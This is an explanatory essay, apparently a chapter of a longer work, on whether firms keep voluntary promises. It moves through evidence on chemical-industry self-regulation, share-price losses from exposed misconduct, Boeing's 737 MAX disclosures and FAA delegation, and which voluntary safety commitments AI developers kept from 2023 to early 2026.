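The method assumes that Dow does not apply what it learns in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana. If it did, the Louisiana plant would probably become cleaner, which would make the programme look better than it was. The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft with a smaller sample, found no reduction in pollution per employee at member plants, and found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution per employee in only some of its models. No version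 found that members on average became cleaner than comparable non-members.

The results for accidents were very different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They again needed a factor that affected whether a firm joined but had no direct effect on the outcome, and chose the share of a firm's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm with a high share had little extra to do if it joined a programme that asked for the same cuts. The equipment that captures the pollutants does little to prevent explosions or falls.

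| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, observed | 1.12 |
| Members, observed | 1.59 |
| Members, as estimated by the model | 1.32 |
| The same members, estimated as if outside the programme | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, but the model implies that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

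The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but probably not as many as the headline figure suggests. The estimated reduction was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The model also estimated that, without the programme, there would be 4.31 accidents per 100 plants in total but 6.7 involving chemical processes or breaches related to the codes, which is impossible because the second group is a subset of the first. A simpler comparison between member plants and similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

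Both findings can be true, because members had more to gain from following some parts of the codes than others. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company that prevents an accident saves on liability and insurance, and that managers can often make a plant safer by paying more attention to it. Cutting toxic releases usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals on the federal register, so a company might spend a great deal and get nothing back. If this explanation is right, members kept the promises that cost less to keep than to break. That fits the defection test well, but neither study tested the explanation directly.

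### Outside certification

The association gradually introduced outside review. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes a voluntary peer review that began in 1996. The reviewers checked that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but they did not measure emissions or look for legal violations.

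By 2002, government rules had come to cover 75% of the programme's original activities. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from it, because firms that had adopted all its practices had no further way to stand out. That year the association announced that it would require certification by independent auditors. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited headquarters and individual plants.

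Researchers tested the change by comparing how the records of member and non-member plants shifted between the years before 2005 and the years after. If emissions fell by 20% at member plants and 15% at non-member plants, they would attribute the extra 5 percentage points to certification. This assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without certification.

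Two studies of third-party certification under Responsible Care found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic and colleagues, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same years and reports no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents.

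Some members may have prepared for the audits between 2002 and 2005, which would make the effect of certification harder to detect. But certification might also have had little effect because a company only had to show that it set environmental goals, measured its progress and corrected problems, not that it reached any particular level of emissions. King and Lenox had asked for informed outsiders with the power to impose sanctions. The auditors were outsiders, but they certified a company's management system, and a company could have a good system while choosing modest goals.

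### Promises under inspection

Responsible Care operated alongside government regulation, but its members mostly answered to each other. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises that American industrial sites made to the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency offered to reduce penalties for companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A company could accept that offer sincerely, or report something minor to look cooperative and then carry on as before.

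Short and Toffel followed sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. As the defection test predicts, sites were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.

Another of their results fits the test less well. Sites that made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to keep it than sites that made it without one. A company under threat may promise whatever will satisfy the regulator, while one that volunteers is more likely to mean it. Sites with a history of poor compliance were also less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst at the sites that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing could add to conventional enforcement but not replace it.

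## What exposure costs a firm, and why Boeing's large stake did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes

Barnett and King used share prices to measure what chemical companies lost when a competitor had an accident. The same method can measure what a company loses when its own misconduct comes to light, which is the stake in the defection test. Studies that use it this way suggest that exposure can be ruinous for a firm that cheats its customers or investors. Boeing had more to lose than almost any company in these studies, but it still left pilots and some regulators uninformed about a piece of software, and two of its aircraft later crashed.

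### Measuring a lost reputation

When misconduct comes to light, investors lower their estimate of the firm's future profits and its share price falls. Part of the fall covers the fines and damages they expect it to pay. If the firm had published false accounts, another part is a correction, because the shares had been overpriced. Economists count the rest as lost reputation:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fines and damages − correction of false accounts

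Suppose a company worth $1 billion admits that it overstated its assets by $60 million, and its market value drops to $620 million. Investors had been paying $1.50 for each dollar of assets, so the correction explains $90 million of the $380 million fall. Fines and settlements explain another $30 million. The remaining $260 million is the reputational loss, which arises because investors expect the company to sell less, get stricter terms from suppliers and pay more for loans.

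*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to American companies that federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Of the 585 cases, 384 had enough data for the full calculation, and the companies in those cases lost an average of 38% of their market value. Reputation accounted for 66.6% of the total loss, about 7.5 times the 8.8% from legal penalties. The other 24.5% was correction.

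For every dollar a company had added to its market value through false accounting, it later lost that dollar and another $3.08, mostly from damage to its reputation. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, so fines alone understate the cost of false accounting. Companies that relied more on unwritten promises to customers and suppliers lost more reputation, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

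Some companies probably falsify their accounts despite the large loss they risk because they expect to get away with it. Karpoff and colleagues could make only a very rough estimate of the chance of detection, because nobody knows how many companies cheat without being caught. Other companies may have been failing already and had little left to lose. About a third of the companies in the study filed for bankruptcy.

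### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

The effect of exposure is hard to measure in American cases because the news comes out in pieces, over more than four years on average. British financial regulators used to announce a case only once, after they had finished investigating and set the penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 of these announcements, from 2001 to early 2011, and kept 40 after removing those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked to the press, or coincided with other news. For each, they measured how the company's share price moved over three days, using much the same method as Barnett and King.

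In 26 of the cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage policies. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, people who did not trade with it. Several banks, for instance, had failed to follow rules against money laundering.

| Average, as a share of the company's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
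|---|---|---|
| Fall in market value | 2.62% | No clear change |
| Fines | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detected |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. All of that loss came from the cases that harmed customers or investors. Companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their size, but their share prices did not clearly move.

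Customers who learn that a bank sold them unsuitable policies can take their business elsewhere, but the victims of a crime funded by laundered money can't, because they aren't the bank's customers.

The difference can decide whether a firm breaks a rule. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could gain $40 million from either kind of misconduct, with an even chance of being caught soon. By the averages above, exposure for cheating customers would cost it $262 million. Its expected loss would be $131 million, so it would comply. Exposure for harming third parties would cost it only the $19 million fine. Its expected loss would be less than $10 million, so it would break the rule.

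The result is similar in a much larger sample for pollution, which mostly harms third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the investment manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut a company's value by 1.69% on average. The loss was larger when the eventual fine was larger, but it did not depend on the type of harm. In the best estimate, damage to reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

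That sample ends before most investors paid much attention to companies' environmental records. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier sample.

The market therefore gives firms little reason to follow a safety rule that protects bystanders, so most of what they stand to lose by breaking it has to come from the law. In a summary for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that regulators should penalise harm to third parties much more heavily than harm to customers. In their sample, fines for harming third parties were only slightly higher than fines for harming customers.

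### The limits of share prices

All these studies cover only companies that were caught, so a large reputational loss is compatible with a great deal of undetected misconduct.

The loss labeled "reputation" is whatever the other terms in the calculation leave unexplained, so it also includes the time managers spend on the investigation, the cost of new controls, and any profit the firm had been making from the misconduct. Armour and colleagues tested whether lost profit explained their results and found no sign that it did, but they had few cases. The 14 involving harm to third parties are too few to rule out a small loss.

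Other errors make the losses look too small. About half of the companies in the American accounting study failed or left the stock market while their cases were under way, so the study could not include all of their shareholders' losses.

Share prices also reflect what investors believe at the time. After the first 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing's shares fell by about 7% in a day, then recovered and reached a record high in early March 2019. A second 737 MAX crashed later that month. Investors had evidently not realised how much Boeing stood to lose.

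### Company staff who represent the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an American airliner in stages. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the rules, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA lets some manufacturers do much of the checking themselves. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* describes how this works at Boeing:

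1. The FAA sets the standards and chooses which tasks to delegate.
2. Boeing's ordinary engineers and factory staff send their data to a special unit inside the company.
3. The unit's members decide whether the aircraft complies. Boeing employs and pays them, but legally they represent the FAA.
4. The FAA supervises and audits the unit.

View from the Wing defends delegation on practical grounds. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, so the agency could not reproduce the company's knowledge. Delegation also frees officials from routine work so they can concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design.

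But the unit's members depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. If members hesitate to report a problem, the FAA may not hear about it, which weakens the condition that someone outside the firm's control can see a breach.

### A competitor's aircraft and a promise about training

In December 2010, Airbus, Boeing's only large competitor, announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but that would have taken years longer to deliver. In August 2011 it chose to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

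Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the new model, the 737 MAX, without expensive simulator training. Boeing made this a design goal and promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so Boeing risked $150 million on this contract alone. A training requirement would also have made the MAX less attractive to every other airline that flew older 737s.

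The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again each time the pilots raised it.

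### What Boeing disclosed

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. Some FAA staff checking the design knew about the extension, but the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not.

According to the statement of facts Boeing accepted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, two of its technical pilots discovered the extension in November 2016 and misled the training group about it. One of them, the chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The FAA then approved a short computer course instead of simulator sessions, and the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

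Boeing was also slow to disclose a simpler fault. The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which most buyers had not paid for. They decided that the fault did not endanger the aircraft and could wait for a software update in 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

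The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators found that everyone on the programme could see the pressure to keep to the schedule. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

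Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the FAA's regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. A firm with a strong incentive to follow the rules can still build something dangerous if the rules do not cover the danger.

### Two crashes and the cost to Boeing

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to redesign the software. In a December analysis, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the redesign.

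On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days. The FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020, when it also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion. About $8.3 billion of that was compensation for airlines, and the rest was the extra cost of slowing and suspending production. Later estimates of the direct cost exceeded $20 billion, nearly twice Boeing's 2018 profit of $10.5 billion. Airlines also cancelled hundreds of orders, although it is hard to say how many they would have cancelled because of the pandemic alone.

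The share-price studies distinguish harm to customers from harm to third parties, and a plane crash falls between the two. Passengers do not buy aircraft, but the airlines that do can demand compensation or buy from a competitor. Boeing therefore faced far more than legal penalties, and the market did impose a large loss, but too late to prevent either crash.

### The defection test with and without hindsight

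Suppose that exposure would cost Boeing $20 billion and that it discounts future money at 10% a year. The defection test then gives the chance of exposure above which concealing the software would not have paid:

| Gain from avoiding simulator training | Break-even chance, loss after 3 years | Break-even chance, loss after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million (the Southwest rebate) | 1.0% | 5.0% |
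| $500 million | 3.3% | 17% |
| $1 billion | 6.7% | 34% |

Nobody outside Boeing knows the full gain, so the two larger figures are only illustrations. The grounding came a little under three years after Boeing extended the software. With that delay, even a gain of $1 billion would not have justified a one-in-ten chance of exposure.

The managers who made the decisions did not have these figures. They could have known that a fatal design fault would be extremely expensive, though perhaps not that it would ground the fleet for 20 months. Most of all, they misjudged the chance of a crash. Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, and Boeing did not share this finding with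 the FAA.

If the engineers' assumption had been right, a crash would have been so unlikely that the size of the stake hardly mattered. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $20,000.

Exposure without a crash would also have cost Boeing little. If the FAA's training group had learned about the extension in 2017, it would probably have required more training, and Boeing would have lost little beyond the savings it hoped to make. Boeing stood to lose the $20 billion only if an aircraft crashed, so the chance of a crash should have deterred concealment, but the engineers thought that chance negligible.

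After the Lion Air crash, that belief was much harder to defend. But Boeing expected to have new software within months, and the risk of a second crash before then may have seemed small compared with the certain cost of grounding the fleet.

### Whether anyone saw a choice to defect

The formula assumes that somebody compares the gain with the loss and decides. At Boeing, hundreds of people worked on different parts of the problem. One engineer asked in 2015 whether the MCAS software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Others decided what to assume about pilots' reactions or negotiated the content of the manuals. House investigators found that Boeing either dismissed employees' concerns about MCAS or dealt with them inadequately (summarised in AirInsight, 2020).

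One reading of this evidence is that Boeing's people mostly made honest mistakes under pressure, and so never faced a choice about whether to break a rule. The Justice Department gave this some support when it said in its settlement that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers did not take part. A jury also acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he had become a scapegoat.

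The other reading is that the company avoided finding out. It wanted to avoid a simulator requirement for commercial reasons, so employees had reason to describe MCAS as a minor addition and no reason to look for evidence that it was more than that. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) lists deception by the company among the causes investigators identified, along with engineering failures and government errors.

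The silence about the broken alert fits the second reading better, because Boeing's engineers knew about the fault and chose to leave it for three years. Even then, they seem to have thought they were postponing a minor repair. The defection test can deter people who know they are taking a serious risk, but it has little effect on those who have persuaded themselves the risk is trivial.

### What managers stood to lose

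Shareholders paid most of the $20 billion. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, was paid $23.4 million for 2018. When the board dismissed him in December 2019, he received no severance but left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares that he had already earned. In 2022 he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors after the crashes.

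Muilenburg had a good deal at stake, and he lost his job, his standing and some of the value of his shares. But no manager could lose anything close to $20 billion. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes, the chief technical pilot.

The difference was even greater further down the company. If a manager on the 737 MAX programme had insisted on simulator training, colleagues and customers would have seen immediately that the manager had missed a target. A manager who kept quiet would probably have changed jobs long before any crash, and investigators might never have traced the decision to one person. The condition that the loss fall on whoever makes the decision was therefore least well met among the people who knew most about the software.

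Paying managers in shares would have only partly closed this gap, because a schedule delay lowers the share price at once, while a hidden fault may not lower it for years.

### The settlements

The 2021 settlement cost Boeing just over $2.5 billion. Airlines received $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, little more than 1% of what the grounding had cost. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the FAA if Boeing met the settlement's terms for three years.

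On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. That May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the plea deal.

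In 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and accepted a new $1.1 billion agreement, which included $444.5 million for the crash victims' families and $455 million that Boeing would spend on its own safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers.

A conviction might have threatened Boeing's government contracts, and the government relies on Boeing for military aircraft. If prosecutors had carried out their threat, they would therefore have hurt the government too. Their position resembled that of Williamson's supplier, which would rather keep a customer than enforce a forfeit.

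### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA could penalize Boeing faster by limiting production. After the panel blew out, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and it did not raise the cap, to 42, until October 2025. Boeing receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so the cap reduced its income immediately. By contrast, the fine the FAA proposed in September 2025 for hundreds of quality violations was $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft.

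The agency also took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after defects in production. FAA officials tried to return this authority in 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 rested on only three inspections. The accident in January 2024 halted the plan.

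The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the agency had found comparable quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, according to FAA (2026). On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA said it would keep inspecting the factories and would have more time to look for problems earlier in production.

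This resembles Harrington's model, in which a firm works its way out of strict supervision by complying. The comparison between alternate weeks is useful evidence, but Boeing knew the FAA was watching for a difference. The comparison also tested only whether finished aircraft matched their approved design. The two aircraft that crashed had a fault in the design itself, and Boeing never lost all of its delegated authority over design work. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years.

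Airlines have not stopped buying from Boeing either. By October 2026 the FAA had certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, and Boeing counted 1,555 orders for it, according to Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. Customers can take their business elsewhere only if a competitor has room for it, and Airbus, the only other large manufacturer, has a waiting list of many years.

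## AI developers' promises, 2023 to early 2026: which were kept

Boeing's regulator could ground its aircraft and cap its production. In 2023 no government had comparable power over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so governments asked them for promises instead. Researchers and campaigners have since compared many of those promises with what the companies published. Their comparisons give some idea of how developers behave when they lose very little by breaking their word.

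### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

1. Test models for dangerous behaviour, with help from outside experts (a practice called red-teaming).
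2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the files that hold a trained model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each major new model.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
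8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The original wording covered only models more powerful than every model already released, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore launch a new model without having to test it or report on it. The September version closed most of this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

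The commitments had no provision for monitoring or penalties. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. (The White House Accord of September 2026 added outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.)

A company that broke these promises mainly risked provoking a law. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and the Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding rules. Binding rules became less likely in January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety, though the commitments stayed in place.

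Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, writes that the public might also turn against a company that went back on its word, and that a court might find it negligent. Courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice that becomes common can turn into a legal standard. But someone must have been harmed before they can sue, so the loss from a lawsuit, like Boeing's $20 billion, depends on an accident rather than on the broken promise. Wildeford accepts that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment for any reason and suffer little immediate harm.

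### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stored its weights securely, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it allowed access only to staff who needed it.

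With 16 companies, that made 480 answers. Two researchers worked them out independently, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

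The companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues put the average at 17% in their summary but 23% in their results table, because the software company Palantir has full marks in the table and zero in the summary. Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. This is surprising because companies had good reason to publicise a reward, which attracts reports only if people know about it.

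A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The low score is therefore weak evidence that companies protected their weights badly.

Some of the scores may also be too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Half of the companies made no audio or image models but still got credit for labelling such models' output.

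Disclosure matters to the defection test even if it is a poor guide to how companies behave. If outsiders cannot tell which companies guard their model weights, the chance of catching one that doesn't stays close to zero until someone steals its weights.

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The Forum looks better than Responsible Care, which tended to attract heavier polluters, but its members include some of the world's richest companies, which can easily afford to write safety reports. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group of companies that had promised nothing, so they could not tell whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

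### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In it, the company would say which model capabilities it treated as dangerous and what it would do when a model reached them.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, each company promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Keeping that promise could mean giving up a product that had been very expensive to develop. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach as long as it published the change and its reasons.

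There was already some reason to doubt that developers would follow through. Four of them had agreed at the earlier Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of the four had still not given it access by late April 2024.

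### Who met the deadline

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the 16 original signatories in these positions:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| Published no framework for severe risks | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

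IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 released their frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, so the deadline probably made some companies act.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, judged the companies more strictly. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says the group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The group gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

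xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to finish its framework by 10 May 2025. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it missed that date too. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the safety report that developers normally publish with a model (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered the omission). That same month, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. xAI did finish its framework later in the year, and xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now promises a detailed report on each of its frontier models.

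Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of Google's promises to the US government and at the summits. Google replied that the release was experimental, and it published a report within weeks.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have penalised any of them. The late companies received some bad press and a few failing grades, but there is no sign that they lost customers as a result.

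Publishing a framework also exposed a company to little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

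### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, commits the company to particular safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

It set itself four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

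The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. If users can get instructions for building a weapon from a competitor's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model may only send them there. OpenAI would then lose business without making anyone safer.

Other developers had already written similar exceptions. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Under Google's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

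Critics worry that these exceptions could lower every developer's safeguards towards those of the least careful developer. If each developer may relax its safeguards until they are only slightly better than a careless competitor's, one bad release can weaken the safeguards on many models. Two months before OpenAI's change, Wildeford warned that competition would push developers to cut corners on safety.

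A threat to match a competitor's bad behaviour can sometimes prevent it. Two firms may keep to an agreement because each knows that breaking it would bring costly retaliation from the other. But if OpenAI weakens its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, most of the resulting harm falls on the public. The competitor loses little, so the clause gives it little reason to be more careful.

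OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions hold. When a competitor publishes no safety report, as happened with xAI's Grok 4, outsiders have little basis for checking any claim by OpenAI that the competitor lacks comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central pledge was to stop training more powerful models if they got ahead of the company's ability to make them safe. Anthropic imagined loosening the pledge only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

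Later versions loosened the policy in stages. The October 2024 footnote extended the exception from rogue states to any developer whose actions posed a serious risk. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) observes that no outside body could object to that revision, demand a justification or impose any consequence.

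Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them.

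Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors kept going.

The company also argued that the science was less clear than it had hoped, so tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had expected governments to introduce rules binding everyone, but American politics had moved away from regulation. No company acting alone could probably achieve some of the old policy's strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments.

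Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the same magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He took it as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

The argument about competitors is hard to dismiss, because a pause by one company might well achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. It made the pledge partly to encourage other developers to make similar promises, which governments could then turn into law. Several developers published frameworks, but most governments did not follow with binding limits. By 2026 Anthropic therefore had new information, and it also had far more to lose by pausing, because its sales had grown enormously. Outsiders cannot tell how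 much each of these factors influenced the company.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

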